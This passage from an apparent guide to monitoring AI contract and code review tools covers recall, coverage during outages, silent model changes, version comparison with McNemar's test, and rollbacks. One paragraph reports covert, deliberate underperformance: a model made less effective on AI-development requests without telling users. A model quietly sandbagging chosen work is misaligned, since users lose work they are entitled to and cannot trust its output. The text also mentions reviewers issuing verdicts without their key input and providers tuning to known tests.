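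Recall on past failures usually understates overall recall, because past failures leave out the problems that were easy to catch. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues, 2026) followed 24,427 screening mammograms read with AI support. Doctors later diagnosed 18 cancers that the screening had missed, and the AI had marked the right spot in only 3 of them (17%). Across all 205 cancers, including those found at screening, it had marked 175 (85%).

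Some failures were not visible in the material originally reviewed. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists re-examine 119 mammograms from women whose cancer appeared between screenings. The radiologists saw signs of cancer in only 31%. Similarly, a supplier's bankruptcy does not prove that the tool missed something in the contract. Before counting a failure as a miss, an expert should decide what a careful reader could have found at the time.

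### Low failure rates at Meta

Failure rates can also seem like a good way to score a reviewer. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, which reviews code changes and can release some without a human reviewer. It reviewed 535,290 changes and released 331,720. Engineers reverted the changes it reviewed one third as often as other changes, and the production incident rate was one fiftieth of the rate for other changes.

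These figures are weak evidence of how well RADAR's AI reviewer finds bugs, because Meta gave it low-risk changes. A separate model scores each change by how likely it is to cause an incident. For code written by people, the default setting admits only the safest 5%. Some automated sources of changes need a record of 60 days without an incident, and Meta excludes certain sensitive code. If the admitted changes would cause one incident per 100,000 and all other changes one per 2,000, the admitted changes would have one fiftieth of the others' incident rate even if the AI reviewer approved everything.

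Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign changes at random, that engineers may fix a fault without declaring an incident, and that it is hard to identify the cause when several changes go live together. The results are good evidence that the whole system, including its selection of changes, can run at this scale with few recorded incidents. To isolate the AI reviewer's effect, Meta could send a random share of the admitted changes to human reviewers instead and compare the outcomes.

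Random assignment removes the selection problem, but serious failures are still rare and slow to appear. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI support in 2021 and 2022. The main outcome was the number of cancers that appeared between screenings or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The confidence interval for the ratio of these rates ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the effect of AI support could have been anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The results appeared in January 2026, more than four years after the first women joined.

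A company would face the same delay. Suppose one in 20 of the serious problems that the hypothetical tool misses leads to a dispute, on average nine months later. At 90% recall, the tool misses problems in 12 contracts a week, which leads to about one dispute every 12 days. If recall falls to 60%, it misses problems in 48 contracts a week and disputes become four times as common, but only after about nine months. By then, the tool will have missed problems in roughly 1,900 contracts.

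### Tracking recall by type of problem

Average recall can stay the same while the tool stops finding one type of problem. In this example, the team tests two versions of the invented tool on the same 200 planted problems.

| Type of problem | Planted | Old version found | New version found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing clauses | 100 | 85 (85%) | 94 (94%) |
| Wrong amounts | 80 | 68 (85%) | 72 (90%) |
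| Automatic renewals | 20 | 17 (85%) | 4 (20%) |
| All | 200 | 170 (85%) | 170 (85%) |

The new version finds 13 more problems of the two common types and 13 fewer automatic renewals. If missing one renewal commits the company to another three years of payments, the new version could cost far more than the old one.

Detection rates often differ by type of problem. In the combined test by Kumar and colleagues, all five models found about 70% of security problems, but four of them found none of the performance problems, such as code that sends far too many queries to a database. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a code change alone doesn't contain enough information to reveal performance problems. A simple program with fixed rules might catch some of them.

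Elusion samples rarely contain enough missed problems to split by type. The sample in the example above contained only four. Planted problems work better because the team chooses how many of each type to include. Twenty of a type are enough to detect a large drop like the one in the table, where the Wilson intervals are 64% to 95% for the old version and 8% to 42% for the new one. They are too few to detect a fall from 85% to 75%.

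The team can plant only the types of problem it has thought of. When an elusion sample or a later dispute turns up a new type, the team should add examples of it to the planted set. This will change the average even if the tool stays the same, so the team should rerun the old version of the tool on the enlarged set before comparing it with the new one.

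## Provider outages and incomplete reviews

Planted problems and elusion samples measure what the tool misses in work it has read. Coverage measures how much of the work due it has read in full:

coverage = reviews completed on the full input / reviews due

Suppose the invented tool finishes 480 of the week's 500 reviews, but ten of those cover only part of the text. Coverage is then 470 / 500, or 94%. The total of 500 has to come from the system where contracts arrive, because the tool's own log has no entry for a contract that never reached it.

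Other measures help to explain why coverage fell.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Failed requests / all requests | A service that rejects or drops requests |
| Timeout rate | Requests that exceed the time limit / all requests | Slow answers that never reach anyone |
| Retries per review | Repeat requests / reviews started | Trouble that later attempts have hidden |
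| Queue age | Time the oldest unreviewed document has waited | Stuck documents, even if no request failed |
| Full-input share | Reviews that read the whole input / reviews completed | Lost pages, attachments or reference documents |

The error rate can rise sharply while coverage hardly changes. If 20% of requests fail at random and the software tries each one up to three times, only 0.2³ = 0.8% of reviews fail, or four a week. A rise in retries is therefore an early warning. In a full outage every attempt fails, so retrying doesn't help until the service returns.

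### Keeping "no findings" apart from "no review"

If the database records zero findings for both sound contracts and crashed reviews, a lawyer may think a crashed review found no problems. Each review therefore needs a status (waiting, failed, partial or complete) that is separate from the number of findings. An empty list means "no findings" only if the review is complete.

The mistake will not stand out in the totals. The invented tool normally reports nothing in 300 of its 500 contracts. If 50 contracts fail at random and the database records them as clean, the total rises to about 320, because about 30 of the 50 would have had no findings anyway. At the rate assumed earlier, about 12 of the 50 contain a serious problem. An elusion sample would mix these with the model's own misses, so the team might rewrite a prompt when the cause was a network fault.

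### How each failure changes the other rates

During a full outage the tool produces no findings, so the override rate and unsupported-finding rate can't be calculated. The chart should show a gap for that period, not 0%. The weekly rates will be based on fewer findings but should stay about the same if the outage affected an ordinary mix of contracts. Reviewers may rush through the backlog afterwards, which could lower the catch rate and therefore the override rate.

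When a provider's error rate rises, some requests fail and others succeed. The override and unsupported-finding rates stay the same if the failures are random across findings, but failures often affect long documents more. Suppose the software splits a long contract into ten parts and sends each in its own request, and 2% of requests fail even after retries. A short contract that needs one request has a 2% chance of going unreviewed, while the long one has an 18% chance of missing the review of at least one part.

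A time limit on slow responses disrupts reviews of long contracts even more. In this example, the tool also produces more wrong findings on long contracts, and reviewers behave as they do in a normal week.

| | Reviews completed | Findings | Override rate | Unsupported-finding rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short contracts | 400 | 600 | 8.9% | 3% | 100% |
| Long contracts | 100 | 400 | 15.4% | 8% | 100% |
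| Normal week, all contracts | 500 | 1,000 | 11.5% | 5% | 100% |
| Week when every long contract times out | 400 | 600 | 8.9% | 3% | 80% |

Both error measures improve in the last row because the hardest work is missing. More than a third of the usual 900 correct findings (336) are missing too.

Retries don't help if a contract takes four minutes to review and requests time out after two. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) describes long requests at Microsoft that timed out for the customer even though the model later finished its work. Engineers then kept connections active, for example by sending the answer in pieces as the model wrote it. At one customer, timeouts fell from 2.72% of requests in February 2025 to 0.47% in March. There was no comparison group, but the fix plausibly explains the drop.

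Error codes can also point to the wrong cause. On 2 June 2026, one OpenAI service responded slowly while another wrongly rejected requests with code 429, which normally means that a customer has sent too many requests (OpenAI, 2026). A team that trusted the code might have cut its own traffic and waited.

Truncated input can raise or lower the rates. If the software sends only the first 20 pages of a 50-page contract, the tool misses every problem in the rest, but it also makes no wrong findings about those pages that it would have made by reading them. However, it may report that the contract has no liability cap when the cap is on page 37. Someone who checks the full contract will label that finding unsupported.

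Automatically switching to a backup model keeps coverage high, but it moves the override and unsupported-finding rates toward the backup's usual levels. The team may then look for a fault in the main model, even though that model has not changed.

### A review that read nothing

Some reviews finish without an error even though their most important input is missing. *AI Reviews That Read Nothing* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes an AI reviewer that reads the release notes for software updates and judges whether each update is safe to apply. To find the notes, Mikhalev's software often guessed the address of a package's code repository from the package's name. For 34 of 100 packages, the guessed repository did not exist.

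The "Thirty-Four Verdicts in a Hundred" in the article's subtitle were packages whose next review would have had no release notes, not completed reviews. Mikhalev describes four completed reviews, all from 10 September, when a single release updated four packages. Each review began with the verdict "needs attention" and noted only in its last section that the release notes could not be retrieved. The verdict was cautious but contained no information about the update. The 34% comes from one practitioner's account of one installation, so it is not an estimate of how often review tools fail in this way.

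Of the 48 packages for which Mikhalev reports a result, 13 had a label naming the right repository, 30 had no label and five had a label pointing to the wrong project, so reading the address from the label would not have solved the problem. Mikhalev's solution was a script that accepts an address only if the repository exists and contains the version in use. If GitHub does not respond, the script records no verdict.

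Before it calls the model, the invented tool could make a similar check by confirming that it has the purchasing rules and the earlier contract, and by comparing the length of the text with the original file. If something is missing, the tool should set the status to "partial", whatever the model writes.

### What incident records show

Two studies of Microsoft's services classify the causes of serious incidents. Ranganathan and colleagues examined 156 incidents from April to June 2025. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses records from June 2020 to February 2024.

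| Ranganathan and colleagues | Share | Chen and colleagues | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that runs the model | 60% | Infrastructure | 27.2% |
| Infrastructure | 20% | Configuration | 24.5% |
| Model configuration | 16% | Code bugs | 21.5% |
| Operations | 4% | Customers' use of the service | 14.1% |
| – | – | Operator errors | 12.7% |

Ranganathan and colleagues count timeouts as a cause, and timeouts make up about 40% of their largest category. Chen and colleagues treat slow service as a symptom and look for a cause behind it. The difference between the columns therefore does not show that the causes changed over time.

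The findings on detection matter more for a team that monitors a review tool. Automatic monitors missed about a quarter of the incidents in the newer study. In the older one, people reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI services and 13.7% in other cloud services, perhaps partly because nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview. In 14.5% of the serious AI incidents, the service returned invalid output or its content filter malfunctioned, without an error message. A provider's status page may therefore show no incident while reviews are failing. Tracking coverage will not catch all of these incidents either, because answers can get worse while the service stays up, as they did during the three faults described in Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

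One of Microsoft's alarms went off when more than 4% of calls failed within an hour. That rule would not suit the invented tool. If its 500 contracts arrive evenly over a 40-hour week and each needs one request, the tool handles 12 or 13 requests an hour, so a single failure would set off the alarm.

Outages are common enough to plan for. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude API, which other companies' software calls, was available about 99.05% of the time over the 90 days to late April 2026. That is roughly 20 hours of disruption. At that rate, the invented tool would have about five failed reviews a week on average, though most would fall on a few days.

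A provider and an independent tracker can report different lengths for the same outage. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), an official status record, first reported errors at 09:49 UTC on 23 November. It named five current models, from Haiku 5.5 to Mythos 5.2, and mentioned others. IsAIDownNow's *Anthropic API problems on 23 November 2026* (2026), which quotes the later official updates, reports that Anthropic deployed a fix at 10:08, 19 minutes after the first notice, but that the tracker did not record normal service until 11:08. By the tracker's count, the outage lasted 78 minutes, which would affect about 16 contracts at the invented tool's pace.

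Service can also fail again after it appears to recover. On 23 July 2026, a network maintenance failure at a supplier disrupted OpenAI's services for nearly seven hours. OpenAI (2026) explains that service had recovered after about three and a half hours, but the supplier's automatic protection against attacks then caused a second wave of disruption. A team that had resubmitted its whole backlog at the first recovery could have seen many reviews fail again. It is safer to run one test contract with known problems, then release the queue gradually. If 12.5 contracts arrive each hour, a seven-hour outage would leave about 88 waiting. A tool that can review 25 an hour would take another seven hours to clear the backlog while new contracts keep arriving.

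### Letting work pass or making it wait

When a review fails, the document can go ahead without it, or wait until a person or a later run has reviewed it. Engineers call these policies failing open and failing closed. Waiting is cheaper on average if:

cost of delay < chance that the review would have prevented a loss × size of the loss

The invented tool normally finds a serious problem in 108 of 500 contracts, or 21.6%. As before, suppose one in 20 such problems leads to a dispute if nobody catches it, and that a dispute costs $20,000. Letting one contract pass unreviewed then costs an average of 0.216 × 0.05 × $20,000 = $216, assuming people would have acted on the tool's finding and nobody else would have noticed the problem. The contract should wait if a day's delay costs $50, but if it is for a spare part and the factory loses $5,000 a day without it, the contract should go ahead, perhaps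 after someone quickly checks the main clauses.

Letting work go ahead without a review makes more sense when people can undo it. If a late review finds a bug in a code change, engineers can often reverse the change, but a signed contract may bind the company for years. Work that goes ahead should still be labeled "not reviewed", stay in the queue for a later run and count against coverage.

The policy can also depend on why the review failed. If documents too long for the tool pass automatically, someone can avoid review by adding pages. These documents should normally wait for a human reviewer, even if the company lets routine work pass during a provider outage.

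Waiting becomes a bigger problem the longer the outage lasts. At half an hour each, 88 contracts would take people 44 hours to read, and reviewers under that much pressure may approve contracts without reading them. The team needs an order of priority before this happens, with the largest and least reversible commitments first. These rules apply only to individual documents, and a review hold on the whole tool needs separate approval.

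### Why a backup may fail at the same time

A second provider reduces the time a review tool has no working model, but it helps less if the two providers tend to fail together. Suppose each provider is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their outages are independent, both are down 0.01% of the time, or less than an hour a year. If the backup is also down for a fifth of the main provider's outage time, the tool has no working model for about 17.5 hours a year.

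On 3 September 2026, three major services had problems within the same few hours. The times below combine Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) with the start times in CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*.

| Service | Disruption (UTC) | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:23 to 16:16 | An infrastructure issue |
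| Grok | From 13:30, for up to about three and a half hours | An outage at the Memphis compute center |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 to 15:17, then a second period | A routing error in the first period |

The companies' statements that day did not establish a common cause. Claude and Grok may have shared one, because SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, apologized to unnamed "compute partners" affected by the Memphis outage. Willison (2026) quotes a SpaceX filing showing that Anthropic agreed in May to rent capacity in SpaceX's Colossus data centers, but Anthropic did not name Memphis as the source of its problem. ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* mentions speculation that people leaving Claude and Grok had overloaded ChatGPT, which would not fit easily with a routing error.

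Even if the outages had no shared cause, a team that used Claude with Grok as its backup would probably have lost both for much of that time. OpenAI might have been a better backup, since the reports name ChatGPT and Codex but not its API. Before choosing a backup, a team should ask both providers which data centers and networks they rely on and whether it can reserve capacity for a day when many customers switch at once.

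A second connection to the same provider is often a sufficient backup. In the study by Ranganathan and colleagues, 150 of the 156 incidents affected only one endpoint, the address to which software sends its requests. A second connection would have been less useful on 23 November, when errors affected many Claude models at once.

### Giving the backup its own baseline

The backup model may report different problems and make different mistakes than the main model. Suppose it produces 100 of the week's 1,000 findings, and 12% of its findings are unsupported, compared with 5% for the main model. The overall rate rises only to 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 12% = 5.7%. That increase could look like normal weekly variation, even though people who read the backup's findings saw more than twice the usual share of unsupported ones.

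The team should calculate each model's rates separately. It also needs figures for the backup before an outage, because a few hours of emergency use will produce too few findings to judge it. Running the backup on copies of 20 contracts a week would give about 200 findings in five weeks if it reports two per contract, as the main model does. Experts can check these findings against the evidence, and the team can use the planted problems to measure the backup's recall. The team can't measure its override rate until reviewers act on some of its findings, so it could let the backup handle a few low-risk contracts in normal weeks.

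## Changes to the model, the prompt and the settings

A team can see in its log when its tool has switched to a backup model. Other changes are harder to notice, such as when a provider replaces the model behind an unchanged name or a colleague edits one line of the prompt. The table lists changes that can alter a tool's findings even when the incoming work stays the same.

| What can change | Who can change it | What the operator can do |
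|---|---|---|
| Model version | The operator, but the provider can retire a version or redirect its name | Request a dated version and log which one answered |
| System prompt (the standing instructions), including examples of good findings | The operator | Number every edit |
| Retrieved context | The operator, and anyone who edits the source documents | Log the version of each document |
| Reasoning effort (how long the model thinks before it answers) | The operator if it sets a level, otherwise the provider | Set every option explicitly |
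| Filters | The operator for its own, the provider for safety filters | Number its own versions and count refusals by the provider's |
| Serving software and hardware | The provider | Detect changes from their effects |

A company that buys a finished review tool controls much less, because the vendor writes the prompt and usually chooses the model and the effort level.

Requesting a dated version, known as pinning, helps only if the provider supports it. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that offer their own models through an API. Five documented a version name that customers could pin, and two published a list of the version each general name currently pointed to. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request was the one the company had evaluated. One general name, deepseek-chat, covered ten documented releases in 19 months,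 so a log that recorded only the name would not have shown the changes. Setting the temperature to 0, which makes a model choose its most likely next word, reduces randomness but does not pin the version.

Moving a tool to a different host can also change its output, even if the model's name stays the same. For example, Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not.

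A provider can also make a model less effective at some kinds of work. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, it was deliberately less effective on requests about building highly capable AI, such as designing a training pipeline. *Behold Mythos!* explains that Anthropic described this limit in the model's system card, but the model did not notify users when it applied. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic backed down after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". A tool that used the model to review training code could have become worse at that work without showing an error.

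### Three overlapping changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had got worse. Anthropic's postmortem of 23 April, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traced the complaints to three separate changes.

| Change | Started | Ended | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
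| Caching bug that deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered the default effort because the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen appeared frozen. Its evaluations had already detected slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic judged the tradeoff worthwhile, but users disagreed. They could raise the effort themselves, but most stayed on the default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible.

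The caching bug came from a change meant to save money and time. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once. Instead, it deleted reasoning at every later turn, so the model kept working with less and less of the reasoning behind its earlier choices, and became forgetful and repetitive. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff all missed the bug. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Engineers needed over a week to find and confirm the cause.

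The third change was a prompt instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt one by one to see what each did (ablation). One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic noted that the instruction hurt performance in combination with other prompt changes, so testing that line alone might not have revealed the problem.

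The three changes started at different times and affected different users. For example, someone with short sessions could be affected by the lower effort but never encounter the caching bug, while the bug could be the only problem for someone who had chosen high effort. Together, the changes looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, and Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in feedback.

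*Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a customer's analysis of logs, apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. It found that Claude had started to read fewer files before editing code and needed more correction. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied that the analysis probably misread some of the data, because Anthropic had stopped displaying the model's full reasoning but had not reduced it. The analysis also does not fully match the postmortem, because it dates the shift from late February, before the first change the postmortem describes. Even so, counting actions such as files read is safer than measuring displayed reasoning, which a provider can hide without changing the model's work.

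Reading the provider's announcements would have helped only partly. Anthropic's executives first pointed to changes listed in the public changelog, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*. Customers could learn about a deliberate change, such as the lower effort, from the changelog, but the provider could not announce a bug it had not yet found.

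Anthropic also reran its own code reviewer on the pull requests that had introduced the caching bug. Given the code repositories needed for full context, the reviewer found the bug with Opus 4.7 but not with Opus 4.6. The test covered a single bug that the engineers already knew about, so it provides little evidence about recall in general. It does suggest that finding a subtle problem can depend on both the model and the context. Anthropic responded by adding support for more repositories.

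Anthropic also promised that more of its staff would use the exact version that customers have. It would run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and continue its ablations. Any change that might make the model less capable would also get a trial period, a broader set of tests and a gradual release.

### Faults below the prompt

The API was unaffected in April 2026, so a review tool that called the models directly would have avoided all three problems. It would not have avoided the faults of August and September 2025, which were in Anthropic's serving software. On 5 August, the software began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic raised the share to 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Routing was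 "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's follow-up requests were likely to go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

Misrouting can be hard to see in the overall rate, as can problems with a backup model. If misrouting doubled the invented tool's unsupported-finding rate from 5% to 10% on 16% of a week's reviews, the overall rate would rise only to 5.8%.

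Two other faults overlapped with the misrouting. One occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other came from a compiler, the software that translates code for the chips, and sometimes made the model discard its most probable next word. A workaround from December 2024 hid the compiler fault until August, when engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

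Anthropic had run benchmarks and released changes to small groups first, but concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Claude also tended to recover from isolated mistakes, so its final scores could look normal despite them. Anthropic then developed more sensitive evaluations and decided to run them continuously on the systems serving customers. A tool's operator can do something similar by sending a few known cases through the live service every day.

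Sometimes an investigation finds no main cause, as when OpenAI looked into complaints about Codex, its programming tool, in October 2025. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports slightly worse results on some older hardware, a decline in performance each time the tool summarized a long conversation to save space, and a bug that affected less than 0.25% of sessions. Evaluations of two months of prompt changes showed no harm. The team could trace individual complaints to the exact hardware involved, which outside customers cannot do.

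### Detecting silent changes from outside

Customers can still find out that something has changed. A model chooses each token, a word or part of a word, from candidates with different probabilities, and some APIs return the highest of these probabilities with the answer. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour, asked for a single token and recorded the logarithms of the probabilities. These vary slightly even if the model stays the same, partly because the provider processes requests in batches and on different machines. The method therefore compares the averages of 24 readings with those of the next 24:

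score = average over tokens of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|

The check flags a change only if the score exceeds 1.0 and is at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

Over more than four months, the method flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints from seven of the ten providers. It flagged none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and 34 of the 37 involved models whose weights are public. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, although one of those said it makes changes regularly. The 37 changes therefore remain unconfirmed. The method also needs probabilities, which only 23% of reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned.

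A second method, B3IT, needs only the model's answers. At temperature 0, a model normally gives the same first token every time, and a small change to the model leaves that token the same. On a few inputs, however, two tokens are almost tied, and tiny numerical differences can tip the answer either way. If the model changes even slightly, one token usually takes a clear lead. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, call these border inputs and use them in three steps:

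1. Send many very short prompts three times each, and keep those that produce more than one answer.
2. Send five of these prompts 50 times each to learn the usual mix of answers.
3. At each later check, send the five prompts three times each and compare the answers with the usual mix.

Using several prompts makes false alarms rare. If a model gives each of two answers to a prompt half the time, three runs of that prompt will all match 25% of the time by chance. This will happen on all five prompts in only about one in 1,000 checks.

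Hourly checks with B3IT would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, or $0.52 for the average endpoint in the live test, which used cheaper models. The search found border inputs on up to 78% of 131 endpoints. In a separate 23-day run, B3IT detected lasting changes on eight of 53 endpoints. One of these changes matched a provider's changelog, which showed that requests for a small Mistral model now went to a different, larger model.

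The 131 endpoints did not include expensive models, so B3IT may work less well on the models that many review tools use. It also fails if the provider hides the model's reasoning, because the team then can't see the first token. The team may have to find new border inputs after each change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids this by using a fixed set of ordinary prompts.

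*You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) compared features of the generated text, such as tone and variety of vocabulary. A review team could try this on the findings it already has, but a new kind of contract would also change the wording of the findings.

All of these methods can show that something changed, but they can't show whether reviews got worse. One of the 37 suspected changes was probably a superficial difference in how the service split text into tokens. Probes can also miss harmful changes. When 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers, an hourly probe would have reached one of those servers about once every five days. A probe sent to the API would also have missed everything that went wrong in Claude Code in April 2026. An alert is therefore a reason to rerun cases with known answers, but these reruns are still useful when there are no alerts.

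### Comparing versions on a frozen test set

When the team plans a change itself, it can test the new version before anyone relies on it. Teams usually do this with a frozen test set, a fixed collection of cases with known answers. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends building the set from core tasks and past failures, and rerunning it whenever the model, prompt, search method or main body of documents changes. For the invented tool, some cases would contain a known problem it should report, and others a sound clause it should not flag.

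A newer model isn't necessarily better. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared versions of models that grade essays. Agreement with human graders rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5, then fell by a larger amount with Sonnet 4.6.

An update can raise a model's average score and still introduce new mistakes. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tested updates to small open models for negative flips, cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. On one set of programming problems, each of five updated models failed between 17 and 40 problems that the old version had solved. No single warning sign predicted the flips across all tasks and updates, so a team has to run the cases on the new version to find them.

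Suppose the team runs the old and new versions of the invented tool on the same 400 cases:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 290 | 30 |
| **Old version wrong** | 14 | 66 |

Accuracy falls from 320 / 400 (80%) to 304 / 400 (76%). The 356 cases with the same result under both versions do not show which is better, so McNemar's test uses only the other 44. If the versions were equally good, about 22 of these should have become wrong and 22 right. The test measures how far the actual split is from that:

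McNemar's statistic = (became wrong − became right)² / (became wrong + became right) = (30 − 14)² / 44 ≈ 5.8

This gives a p-value of about 0.02, meaning that two equally good versions would produce a split at least this uneven about 2% of the time. An exact version of the test treats the 44 cases as coin tosses. It gives almost the same answer and is safer when few cases change. The estimated drop is (30 − 14) / 400, or four percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 0.8 to 7.2 points.

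Running both versions on the same cases makes a drop much easier to detect. If the 80% and 76% had come from two separate sets of 400 cases, the p-value would have been about 0.17, and the team could easily have dismissed the drop as chance.

A decline is much harder to detect with a small test set. With 100 cases, a similar result might be eight that become wrong and three that become right, for an exact p-value of about 0.23. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) omits McNemar's test on its smaller benchmarks for this reason. Even with 400 cases, if 11% switch between right and wrong, as in this example, a true drop of three percentage points would reach significance less than half the time. The team would need almost 1,000 cases for an 80% chance of detecting it, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that a change is safe.

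Someone should also read the 30 cases that became wrong, in case most are of one costly type, such as automatic renewals. If the team changed both the model and the prompt, it should test each change separately and both together, or it won't know which one to fix.

### Repeating runs to allow for randomness

Some verdicts will change even if the two versions are identical. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus 5 judged the same 18 flawed items twice. It rejected nine the first time and eight the second, but its verdict changed on seven of the items.

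Random changes like these go in both directions, so they do not bias McNemar's test, but they make a real decline harder to detect. Because of them, a single run also cannot show which of the 30 cases the new version has broken. The team can run each version five times and compare the majority result for each case. It should still count 400 cases, not 2,000, because five attempts at one contract give little information about other contracts. Before testing the new version, the team can compare the old version with itself to see how many changes to expect from randomness alone.

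### Trying the new version on live work

A frozen test set may not resemble this week's contracts, so the next step is to run the new version in parallel on live work while reviewers see only the old version's findings. This roughly doubles the cost of running the model, but a mistake by the new version can't affect a decision.

Experts need to check only the findings that differ between the old and new versions. Suppose the old version reports 1,000 findings in a week and the new one reports 960, with 820 in common, so the new version has dropped 180 findings and added 140. Experts check 50 from each group and find that 40 of the dropped ones and 45 of the added ones are correct. If those rates hold for all the dropped and added findings, the new version loses 144 correct findings and gains 126, while it removes 36 wrong findings and adds 14. It therefore reports about 18 fewer real problems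 and 22 fewer false ones. Samples of 50 are too small to confirm such small differences, but they would reveal a large loss of correct findings.

A team can measure the new version's override rate by releasing it gradually, but not by running it in parallel with the old one. The team sends a random 5% of contracts to the new version, then perhaps 25%, then all of them, and compares the two versions over the same week. Random assignment gives both versions a similar mix of work.

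The first stage can catch only serious failures. Five percent of the invented tool's work is 25 contracts a week, with about 50 findings and 40 recorded decisions. At the normal override rate, people would override the tool in four or five of those decisions. If the rate doubled, they would override it in about nine, but even at the normal rate, chance would produce nine or more overrides in roughly one week out of 30. The team should therefore stay at each stage long enough to collect useful numbers, and check coverage and seeded errors as well. It should release one change at a time, since overlapping releases would recreate the confusion of April 2026.

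### Rolling back

Rolling back to the previous version is quick if the team has saved the model version, prompt, examples, settings and filters together as one numbered release. Restoring only the old prompt creates a combination that nobody has tested.

The old model also has to be available. Providers retire models on their own schedules, and Abraham and Bucknall found that the retirement dates can differ between hosts. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's service listed it until 10 September. A team should check the retirement date before relying on an old version, and test a replacement while both still work.

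A team can roll back a change without proving that it caused the problem. In September 2025, Anthropic reversed the change on Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it could not reproduce the compiler fault there. For a review tool, a few days on the old version usually do much less harm than a few days of missed problems, unless the new version fixed something serious.

A rollback doesn't correct reviews that people have already used. The caching bug in Claude Code lasted 15 days, and in that time the invented tool would review about 1,070 contracts. The team can use the version numbers in the log to find the contracts to review again, and can begin with those that nobody has signed.

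### When the frozen set gets old

A frozen test set slowly becomes less useful because suppliers adopt new templates and a change in company policy can make an old "correct" answer wrong. If the set still contains mostly last year's contracts, a version can score well on it and do badly on current work.

If the team publishes its cases, the cases and their answers may also end up in a later model's training data, a concern that Dima and colleagues raise about common benchmarks. Abraham and Bucknall warn that providers may optimize for a known set of tests while behavior changes elsewhere. They suggest rotating the tests or keeping some private.

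The team can cause a subtler leak by choosing prompts based on their scores on the set. If it tries 20 equally good prompts on the 400 cases, and any two of them differ on 11% of the cases, the best score will be about two percentage points above the average by luck alone. As with elusion samples, the final comparison therefore needs cases that were not used to choose the prompt.

Replacing a quarter of the cases every three months keeps the set current. As with planted problems, the team should rerun the version in use on the new set before comparing it with the next version.

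## Setting thresholds that separate drift from chance

Every measure described so far changes from week to week, even if the tool, the work and the reviewers stay the same. For each one, a team has to ask both whether it has moved away from its baseline and whether its level is acceptable, because a measure can pass one of these tests and fail the other.

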